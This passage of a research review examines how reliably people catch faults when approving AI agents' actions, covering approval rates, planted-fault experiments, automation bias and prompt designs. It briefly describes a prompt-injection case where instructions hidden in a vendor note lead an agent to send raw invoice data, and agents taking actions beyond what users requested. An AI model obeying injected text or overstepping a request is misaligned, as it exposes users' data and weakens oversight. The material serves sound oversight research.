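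The catch rate, the share of faulty proposals that people reject, distinguishes between these reviewers. But calculating it requires a list of all the faulty proposals, including those nobody noticed, and an ordinary audit trail has no such list.

An approval rate can still set a ceiling. People cannot reject more faulty proposals than they reject in total, so

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / share of proposals that are faulty

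A high approval rate is alarming only when faults are known to be common. If people approve 97% of proposals, they reject 3%, so if 5% of proposals are faulty, they catch at most 0.03 / 0.05 = 60% of the faults. If 20% are faulty, they catch at most 15%. If only 1% are faulty, they could be catching every fault.

The faulty MOOSE input files suggest that people may often approve simulation work without checking it. But the tests of *MarkovSim* don't show how carefully people check, because the reviewer was another LLM. It had no memory of previous checkpoints, so earlier approvals could not make it less careful.

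### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the share at 97%.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 3% of the commands deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The rate may have risen from 93% because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, rather than because users became less careful.

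Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This is evidence that they don't approve everything. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, so it gives the user more to judge than a single command does. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, and users may reject a reasonable plan to ask for a different one, so the gap doesn't prove that people catch a larger share of the faults in plans.

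The approval rate also omits people who have stopped seeing prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nobody reviewed the agent's actions in those sessions beforehand, but the approval rate doesn't count them.

### One dangerous command in each session

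Measuring how often people catch a fault requires planting one and seeing who notices. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

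The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, an LLM that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
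| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

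With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less certain that the figure applies to people working on their own projects. The testers had no such projects at stake, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

The planted faults were also dangerous commands, not scientific edits. A programmer can recognise many destructive commands on sight, whereas 0.09 looks like any other transmission rate. But a scientist who has worked on the epidemic model for years knows the previous rate, and may have only a few edits to approve in a day. The catch rate for model edits could therefore be lower or higher than 13.6%.

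Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to justify making automatic review the default in Claude Code. It did not publish the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that automatic review beats constant prompting, but points out that the automatic reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted independent confirmation of another claim in the announcement, about attacks hidden in web pages and files. The tester experiment would also benefit from independent confirmation.

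The comparison is between the automatic reviewer and typical human reviewers, not careful ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that handing the job to the automatic reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A higher catch rate in everyday tasks

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve each of the agent's 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, and the group blocked about 60% of these.

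Their overall approval rate works out at roughly 73%, far below the 97% for Claude Code, partly because faults were so common that even a perfect reviewer would have approved only 11 of the 18 actions (61%). The prompts also described each action in plain language, and there were too few of them to tire anyone much.

Approval varied greatly by action. Only 7 of the 34 participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested either action. The phone call seems helpful, and so does a misread model edit, because the user asked for fewer contacts and 0.09 looks like what they asked for.

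### When nobody looked, or looking would not have helped

Some of the damage that agents do after a supposed human review has little to do with inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, mostly from coding. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or software weaknesses. User review was a contributing factor in 105 reports, which fall into two overlapping groups.

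In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to act without asking and so never saw a proposal to judge. Zhong and colleagues attribute this choice largely to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

In 31 reports, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A scientist who approves `python3 run_model.py` also authorises code they haven't read if the script has changed since they last read it. In another report, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. An agent with that permission could also replace 0.3 with 0.09 in a model file without asking.

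A careful reader might also have approved in the 31 cases, so it would be unfair to call them rubber-stamping. A low catch rate can mean that people aren't reading the prompts, or that the prompts don't give them enough information to catch the problem.

The reports can't show how often either problem occurs, because people rarely post about an agent that behaved well or a bad command they refused in time.

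### How software practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests:

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
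| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

These are volunteers' descriptions of themselves, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. One interviewee said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring", and another described hardly reviewing anything when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software should not treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

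In the same survey, about 77% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Most were also more willing to give permission when the access was clearly limited (81%) and less willing when a request did not fit the task (67%).

These habits are sensible for protecting a computer, but they give mixed guidance on the epidemic model. The change to 0.09 should attract attention because it writes to a file. Otherwise it looks safe, since it affects one number in one file and the user has just asked to change that number. But an agent that has misunderstood a request will usually still propose something that appears to fit it.

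### Habituation and automation bias

Psychologists studied why people overlook faults like these long before LLMs existed. One cause is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it with brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment. Over three weeks, people became much less likely to heed permission warnings, but the decline was far smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

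Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two of them in the field, on how people used to everyday notifications also respond less to security warnings. This can happen even if they can tell the two apart. After fifty prompts about reading files and drawing graphs, a modeller could respond less to one asking them to approve a change to the transmission rate.

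The other cause is automation bias, or excessive trust in automated output. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment. In it, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers without it performed better.

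Researchers distinguish two errors that people make with an automated aid: missing a problem because the aid didn't point it out (an error of omission) and following a wrong recommendation (an error of commission). A user who checks only the assumptions that the agent marked as doubtful risks an error of omission. A user who accepts "0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09" because the agent did the calculation makes an error of commission if that calculation is wrong for the model.

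An imperfect aid can still be worth having. *Automation*, a NASA report from the same line of research, compared people's responses to identical events with and without an aid. The aid caused the omission errors, but it modestly improved performance on the events where it made no mistake.

Habituation and automation bias need different remedies. Habituated users barely read the prompt, so showing fewer prompts should help. That would not fix automation bias, which can affect even users who read every word. Automation bias may get worse as agents improve, because each correct proposal gives users another reason to trust the next one.

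A model can still end up with fewer errors when users check less, if the agent also makes fewer faulty edits. Suppose 10 of 200 edits are faulty and the user catches half, so 5 get through. If a better agent makes only 4 faulty edits and the user, now complacent, catches 13.6% of them, about 3.5 get through. Confirmation contributes much less in the second case, because the user catches about 0.5 faults instead of 5.

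Making people responsible for their approvals may not be enough to make them check. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. By the same logic, adding Okafor's name to the audit trail would not by itself make Okafor more careful.

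Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had never appeared. An approver who remembers checking the calculation may therefore be wrong, which is another reason to measure how often approvers catch errors instead of asking them how carefully they read.

### What is known about scientists

No published experiment appears to have measured how many faults scientists catch when they approve an agent's edits to their own simulation models. The closest evidence concerns AI-written research code in general. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of researchers at American universities. Each respondent described one task for which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. The shares below are of the 506 accounts that were clear enough to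 classify, and one account could mention several methods:

| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

The most common check was running the code, which would not reveal the misread edit. Checking by hand, which would reveal it, appeared in only six accounts. However, most of the tasks involved handling data, drawing graphs or fixing bugs, where running the code and looking at the result may be enough. Some respondents probably also made checks that they didn't mention.

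O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between the checks people described and how confident they were in their own evaluation. People were more confident if they trusted the tool or thought they could do the task without it. A scientist's assurance that they checked an edit properly is therefore weak evidence of how they checked it.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist directing a team of agents through three sessions of X-ray measurements on tiny crystals, which took more than 50 hours in total. LLMs reviewed the complete transcripts to identify who had introduced each error and who had caught it. Cases where the scientist caught an agent's error made up 18% of all corrections in the first and third sessions and 8% in the second.

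These figures are shares of the errors that somebody caught, so they don't give the share of all errors that the scientist caught. The transcripts would not identify an error that both the scientist and the agents missed. If the scientist made 18 of 100 corrections, there might have been no uncaught errors or a hundred.

In the third session, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and an agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist then saw on a map of the results that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 millimetre grid. The code had not applied the correct setting, and someone who had only approved the setting would have missed this. The agents also caught some of the scientist's errors, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

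Most reports of scientific work with agents contain even less. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study in stellar spectroscopy, lists several decisions the human author made but acknowledges that it has no complete count of the author's interventions.

### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test would plant known faults among real edits and record which faults scientists approve. The participants should be experts working on their own models, because knowing the model is their main advantage over Anthropic's testers. They would consent in advance to the possibility of deliberate faults in some proposals, without knowing which or how many. The study would run for weeks of normal work, so that boredom, deadlines and growing trust in the agent could affect how they review proposals, as they usually would.

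The planted faults should be of several types, because each would point to a different weakness:

| Planted fault | Example in the epidemic model | What a low catch rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 0.09 instead of 0.21 | People don't repeat the calculation |
| Unrequested change | Correct transmission rate, but the recovery rate also rises to 0.14 | People stop reading when they find the line they expected |
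| Inconsistent equations | Fewer people leave the susceptible group, but just as many enter the infected group | People don't follow an edit through the rest of the model |
| Tacit default | A new script that doesn't set the time step | The proposal needs to show defaults |

The faults should also vary in size. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, or 44% overall. Moderate errors deserve particular attention because they can corrupt a simulation without crashing it, as the 3-femtosecond time step can.

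In *EduPanel*, the experts also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. The model-editing experiment likewise needs to measure how often scientists reject correct edits, because a scientist who rejected every edit would catch all the faulty ones but get no benefit from the agent. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that scientists may trust agents too much and not validate their work fully, but says too little trust is arguably worse. Participants should also give a reason for each rejection, so that rejecting a faulty edit for an unrelated reason doesn't count as catching the fault.

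To tell whether scientists approved faulty edits without checking them or couldn't see the faults, the researchers could later show the same scientists similar edits and tell them that each contains a fault. If the scientists now find the types of fault they approved during normal work, they could have caught them then but didn't look closely enough. If they still can't find them, the proposals probably show too little information, or the faults are too subtle to catch by reading.

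The faults must not end up in published science. The software could apply the altered edits to a copy of the model and reveal them before any results leave that copy. Revealing each fault immediately would be safer still, but it would remind people to be vigilant and raise the measured catch rate above its normal level.

The planted faults must also be rare, or the scientists will learn to expect them, so the study must be large. With 40 scientists reviewing 100 edits each and one planted fault in every 20 edits, there would be 200 faults, or 50 of each type. If people caught half the faults of one type, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, and somewhat more because each scientist contributes several decisions. That would be too imprecise to rank the types of fault exactly, but precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 13.6%.

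## Prompts and rules designed to improve the decision

People sometimes approve a faulty edit because the prompt omits the evidence they need or makes it tedious to check. A designer can change the prompt to state what the edit would do, present the edit in a more readable form, or include results from a trial run. Users can also make some decisions in advance so that they see fewer prompts. Researchers have tested these remedies in office tasks, web browsing, map-making and simulated factories, but none of their user studies involved scientists approving changes to simulation models.

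### Showing what the action would complete

An approval prompt usually describes only the agent's next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this is not enough to catch a problem. A user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

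PegasusAI Studio has the same gap, because its agent can freely edit the files in a workflow folder and needs approval only to submit the run. The agent might set the transmission rate to 0.09 at step four and ask at step nine to run the epidemic model for 300 days.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software records every tool call and tracks which files the agent made from which others. The prompt shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a short description of what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the user reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this description. The prompt does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with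 the restriction.

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four prompts. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions involving email, documents or purchasing, making 960 decisions in total. Half of the actions were unsafe, meaning they violated the user's restrictions.

| Prompt | Information shown | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time |
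|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's restriction and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

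Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger.

It is uncertain whether the ledger's organisation caused that last drop. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger, but each set of 120 decisions came from only 20 people, so a few unusually careful people in the ledger group could have produced much of the difference. After adjusting for variation between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They found no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with each prompt.

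The ledger also has drawbacks. If the rates in the table applied to 200 edits, 10 of them faulty, the ledger would help the user catch about three more faults than the conventional prompt, but the user would also reject about 11 more good edits and spend nearly an hour longer on the decisions. Catching the extra faults could justify this for an epidemic model that informs public policy, but might not for an afternoon of trial and error. The benefit in real use might be smaller, because the study participants saw a violation in every second prompt and so had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's coding testers, who each met one planted command in a session, caught only 13.6% of these commands.

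For the epidemic model, a prompt of this kind could contain:

- **Request:** "Cut contacts by 30%"
- **Action:** run the model for 300 days
- **Consequence:** this run uses a transmission rate of 0.09, written at step four. The rate was 0.3, so it falls by 70%.

The user can now compare 30% with 70% without doing arithmetic. Ordinary code should calculate the 70%, because an agent that has misread the request would probably describe its edit as the cut the user wanted. This works well for a single number, but if the agent replaces one equation with another, there may be no equally simple way to describe the effect.

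The statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software behind the ledger missed 7 of 120 violations and was inconclusive on another 6. Participants in the user study saw only correct statements, so it is unknown whether people would notice a wrong one.

### Faster checking, more confidence in mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a clearer display can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. The paper studied an agent that browses the web to answer questions. In the first study, 12 people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the children's price and used an estimate, and only three of those six users noticed.

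The researchers then designed a display that listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

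| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when participants spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first row were calculated from the published accuracy and confidence figures. The small gain in overall accuracy, from 73% to 77%, came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary record. With so few participants, the differences in time and confidence are rough estimates.

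Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They had added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a check mark next to any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. The ledger avoids this by relying on recorded tool calls and leaving the verdict to the user.

In the epidemic example, a green check mark from the agent next to "contacts cut by 30%" could therefore do harm. Showing the old and new rates without judging the change would be safer. Listing assumptions still seems worthwhile, since participants in an earlier round praised the lists and two used them to find errors.

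### Restricting the agent to readable edits

An edit is harder to check when it is surrounded by unfamiliar code. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed scientists at a research university and warned that generated code could influence the parameters of an analysis without the scientist knowing. One remedy is to limit the kinds of edit an agent can write.

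*On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows* (Lekshmi P and Karanjkar, 2026) describes FactoryFlow, an open-source system for building simulation models of factories. FactoryFlow is designed to improve the human's decision by separating a model's structure from its parameters. The LLM turns the user's description into machines, buffers and connections. Statistical software estimates parameters such as processing times from sensor data, with settings that an expert can adjust.

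FactoryFlow also makes the LLM build the structure from a library of components that its developers have validated. The LLM chooses and connects the components but does not write the code that simulates them. The user receives the short program with a block diagram and can change the program, the original description or the LLM's assumptions before accepting the model.

The program stays short because it can use loops. Suppose a user requests a grid of 100 by 100 machines, each connected to its four nearest neighbours. Listing every machine and connection would take more than 50,000 lines, but a loop takes about five. In the published example, the loop connects each machine to the one on its right and the one below. A reader can see this at once and ask whether the connections run both ways, as the request requires, which hardly anyone would think to ask while reading 50,000 lines.

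Shorter programs also gave the LLM fewer chances to make mistakes. Lekshmi P and Karanjkar tested FactoryFlow on 35 factory models and compared the two formats on some of them. For a simple production line with a few extra buffers, the full list contained 10 errors and the short program contained 2. The LLM still made errors on irregular layouts. In some models, it connected parallel production lines to a single shared source that the description did not mention. The tests used one LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not measure how many of its errors users would catch.

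A block diagram would show the shared source but might not show a wrong setting. When a description did not specify how to distribute items among machines, the LLM chose to send them to each machine in turn. The diagram could look the same if the LLM had chosen a different rule.

Validated components would prevent one of the errors in the epidemic model. A "transfer" component could subtract people from one group and add the same number to another, so an agent could no longer change one side of the transfer and forget the other. It would not prevent the wrong rate, because 0.09 is a valid input. For that, the model could have a setting called "contact reduction", from which fixed code calculates the transmission rate:

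transmission rate = 0.3 × (1 − contact reduction)

The correct edit would then change the setting from 0% to 30%, and the misread edit would change it to 70%. The number the user has to approve would be in the same terms as the request.

A library of prewritten components limits flexibility, because someone has to write each component in advance and the library may not include a scientist's new idea. Separating out the parameters also has a limit. Software can estimate the current transmission rate from past cases, but if nobody has tried a 30% cut in contacts, those cases may not show what it would do.

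### Seeing an edit in the controls

A graphical interface can also show users what an LLM has changed. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people, mostly data journalists, to make interactive maps with three tools: a graphical map editor, the same editor with an LLM added, and GitHub Copilot, which wrote code on request.

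The LLM in the editor could make only the edits available through the editor's controls, such as colouring areas by a column of data, and could not freely rewrite the map's code. When it made an edit, the controls moved to the new settings, as if the user had changed them.

In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, one participant asked the LLM to group data "by increments of 0.25". The map changed, and the participant saw in the controls that the LLM had switched to equal intervals, which was only part of the request. The researchers report that the controls were essential for working out what the LLM had done and that the map alone often did not show the extent of a change. They observed five participants and did not count the errors caught.

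The controls did not always help. Another participant asked for a map coloured by the Democrats' percentage lead, but the LLM used the total number of votes. The map looked plausible and the participant didn't notice the mistake. This closely resembles the 0.09 error, because in both cases the wrong choice was valid and visible in the interface.

All 18 participants completed a set task with each version of the editor, compared with nine using Copilot. That gap would probably be smaller today, because a newer coding agent later completed two of the three set tasks without help. Participants made only 6% of their edits through the LLM when they had both options, so the study contains few LLM edits to learn from.

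The edits took effect immediately, so participants could only review changes after they were made. A simulation tool could instead show the proposed settings in its controls, with the old values beside them, and wait for approval. Ziegler and colleagues caution that their findings may apply only in fields where graphical tools are already common. System dynamics is one such field, and Stella's users work with diagrams of stocks and flows. A simulator that people run from long text files would need a graphical interface first.

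### Running the change before approval

The software can also apply the change to a copy of the model, run it, and show the results before the user decides. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) built such a system for four virtual production lines where robot arms sort surgical instruments. They call the simulation a digital twin but have not yet compared it with physical equipment.

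An operator types a request, and an LLM turns it into structured requirements. The system generates several candidate strategies, simulates them, and discards any that fail a fixed requirement such as a minimum throughput. It shows the operator the best remaining strategy and the evidence for it. The operator can accept the strategy, revise the request or cancel. Wang and colleagues note that LangChain, a general toolkit for building agents, similarly lets a user approve, edit or reject an action.

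In one test, the request was for at least 90 instruments an hour on the first line. The simulation reached 91.6, and the system recommended the strategy. In another, the request was for at least 120 an hour on every line. All three candidates failed, so the system asked for a revised request. Here the trial runs gave the operator information they could not have learned from reading the proposal.

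A different test exposed the main weakness of previews. A trial run shows what an edit does, but the user still has to judge whether it is the edit they wanted. In this test, the request was to sort all other instruments before scissors, but the LLM turned this into "first come, first served". The simulation followed that rule and reported no deviation from it. The strategy was eventually rejected because its throughput was too low, not because of the misreading.

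Ko and Lin found that 18 of 28 test cases went as expected. They played the operators themselves, so their results do not show whether other people would make better decisions with simulated evidence. Simulation took 164 seconds on average, and the whole process, including record-keeping, took 608 seconds.

For the epidemic model, a preview could compare the current model with the proposed one:

| | Current model (0.3) | Correct edit (0.21) | Misread edit (0.09) |
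|---|---|---|---|
| Most people infected at once | about 300,000, on day 61 | about 170,000, on day 105 | 10, on day 0 |
| Infected by day 300 | about 94% of the city | about 82% of the city | about 95 people |

The user would see only one of the two proposed versions beside the current model. With 0.21, the epidemic is later and smaller, as one would expect from a moderate cut in contacts. With 0.09, the epidemic never starts, which should make an epidemiologist suspicious, because after a 30% cut each early case would still infect about two other people.

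Previews can also bias the decision. A user who sees the results before deciding may question only the unwelcome ones, or keep revising the edit until the model produces the result they hoped for. To reduce this risk, the software could ask the user to check the diff and write down roughly what they expect before it shows the results. This would take more time, and the studies discussed here did not test it.

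The epidemic model runs almost instantly, so a preview is quick. A large simulation may take hours on a shared computer, and a full trial run would use the resources that the approval was meant to protect. The software could use a coarser grid or simulate a shorter period, but some faults would then stay hidden. For instance, a 30-day preview of the epidemic would show about 270 people infected at once with the correct edit and 7 with the misread one, both tiny numbers in a city of one million.

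### Deciding in advance with standing rules

Even with better prompts, users must still make a decision each time. Standing rules can settle some decisions in advance, but they may not fit later situations. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions with five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

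Yan also used the simulated day of 18 actions to test whether standing rules protect people from overreach, meaning the seven actions that went beyond the user's requests. The 113 participants included two groups besides the one that approved every action. In one, an automatic reviewer passed 8 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant. In the other, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

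The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). Of the 140 standing rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so most overreach actions still came to participants as prompts. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Overly permissive rules were therefore not the main reason for the difference.

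People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. The comparison is not entirely fair, because "never" rules had already removed some actions that cautious people would have refused. But 60% of all overreach actions went through with standing rules, including those settled by a rule, so differences in which prompts people saw don't fully explain the gap. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment was not designed to explain the difference.

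People did not always follow their own earlier preferences either. Before the simulated day, some had said the agent should never take certain actions. In 56 cases, a participant later received a prompt under an "ask" rule for an action they had ruled out. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Participants who used them spent 129 seconds on their decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action. The difference was too uncertain to show that the rules saved time. Any time saved could grow with longer use, because people set the rules only once.

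"Ask" was an understandable choice for spending, sending and deleting, since each category included actions that the task required. The task did not require reading private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked two overreach actions without hindering the task. However, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it, not knowing in advance which actions the rule would affect. Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions each rule would refer back to them, and offering narrower rules based on their repeated decisions.

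These participants spent about 11 minutes on a fictional day with nothing at stake. A scientist knows their own model much better and may be more willing to set firm rules for it. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the rule "always ask before changing a parameter". The rule ensures that the user sees a prompt for the change to 0.09, but they are just as likely to approve it as they would be with any other prompt.

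Rules can also permit changes that the user didn't ask for. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has requested. For example, a rule that allows changes to the transmission rate permits both 0.21 and 0.09, even though only one is the 30% cut the user requested.

"Never" rules are more useful for the parts of a model that should stay fixed. If doctors have measured how long patients stay infectious, the scientist could forbid the agent to change the recovery rate. That would block the unrequested change from 0.1 to 0.14 even if the scientist overlooked it in the diff. But if a new variant of the disease made people infectious for longer, the rule would also block the correct update until the scientist changed the rule.

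## What automatic checks can take over from the person

Software can enforce a rule against changing the recovery rate without prompting the person, by comparing the old and new values. It could also take over many more of the decisions that now go to the person, and there is a reasonable case for this. In the largest experiment, Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automatic reviewer caught 89%. Software also doesn't get tired, so its fiftieth check is as thorough as its first. And every prompt interrupts the scientist's work.

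The testers' catch rate may not apply to scientists reviewing their own models. Automatic checks don't tire, but they repeat their own mistakes, and an LLM reviewer can give different answers to the same question. Confirmation prompts take time, but so do checks, because someone has to write them and they sometimes reject good work.

Software can test only what someone has specified. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked coding agents to build models of devices from descriptions and recorded measurements. One agent modelled a battery-powered motor driving a load. Its model matched every measurement to within about the sensor noise and passed five experiments the agent had never seen. Yet over the first experiment, the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. A real motor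 of this type has a single constant that links current to torque and speed to voltage, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers.

A power balance, which compares power in with power out, exposes this fault immediately. Frochte and Schmidt added that check only after a delivered model had raised the question. A person first had to think of the check, but software could then apply it to every model of this kind.

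### Checks on the script

Mohanty and colleagues measured how much it helps to have one LLM write a script and another review it, as ChatAtom does. They gave each of six LLMs the same eight requests for molecular simulations three times, for a total of 144 scripts per set-up. Three of the requests asked for a quantity with a published reference value, so they could also check whether the result was correct for 54 of the 144 scripts.

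| Set-up | Scripts that ran (of 144) | Correct results (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 92 | 25 |
| ChatAtom's writer and reviewer | 123 | 43 |
| The same, with extra scripting rules | 132 | 50 |

Some of the mistakes produced no error message. To find the energy needed to remove an atom from a copper crystal, a script has to record the crystal's energy, remove the atom and compare the new energy with the old. Of the scripts that LLMs wrote alone, 15 ran, and seven of those stored the formula for the energy instead of its value. LAMMPS then recalculated the "old" energy after the atom was removed, so the damaged crystal was compared with itself. Only one of 15 ChatAtom scripts contained this mistake, and none did with the extra rules.

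The result in the last row of the table is probably too favourable, because the developers wrote the extra rules in response to failures on the same eight requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect either, because ChatAtom's LLMs also had a basic set of rules and up to three attempts.

Each request also fixed the material, the system size, the procedure and the formula for the forces between atoms. The benchmark therefore measures how well a script carries out choices that someone has already made. In the copper demonstration, where the request left those choices open, the script ran without trouble but simulated blunt notches instead of a sharp crack.

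### Checks on each modelling step

*MarkovSim* checks a model while the agent is building it. Its tests used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends, heats up or vibrates. The engineer first approves a problem specification and a plan. Each step of the plan has a contract that states what the step should achieve, which operations and values it needs, and how to verify it. For each step, the agent does the following:

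1. It makes a temporary copy of the model as it stood after the last completed step.
2. It writes a script for the new step and runs it on the copy.
3. It checks whether the simulator reports an error.
4. It compares the copy with the contract, by reading back values such as the number of elements and by looking at a picture of, say, the direction of a load.
5. If both checks pass, it commits the step, which updates the real model. Otherwise, it diagnoses the fault, revises the script and tries again.

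During this work, the agent consults the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision needs engineering judgement, or when a step still fails after a set number of attempts. In the tests, another LLM stood in for the engineer. The agent consulted it about seven times per run, and it approved the work about 80% of the time.

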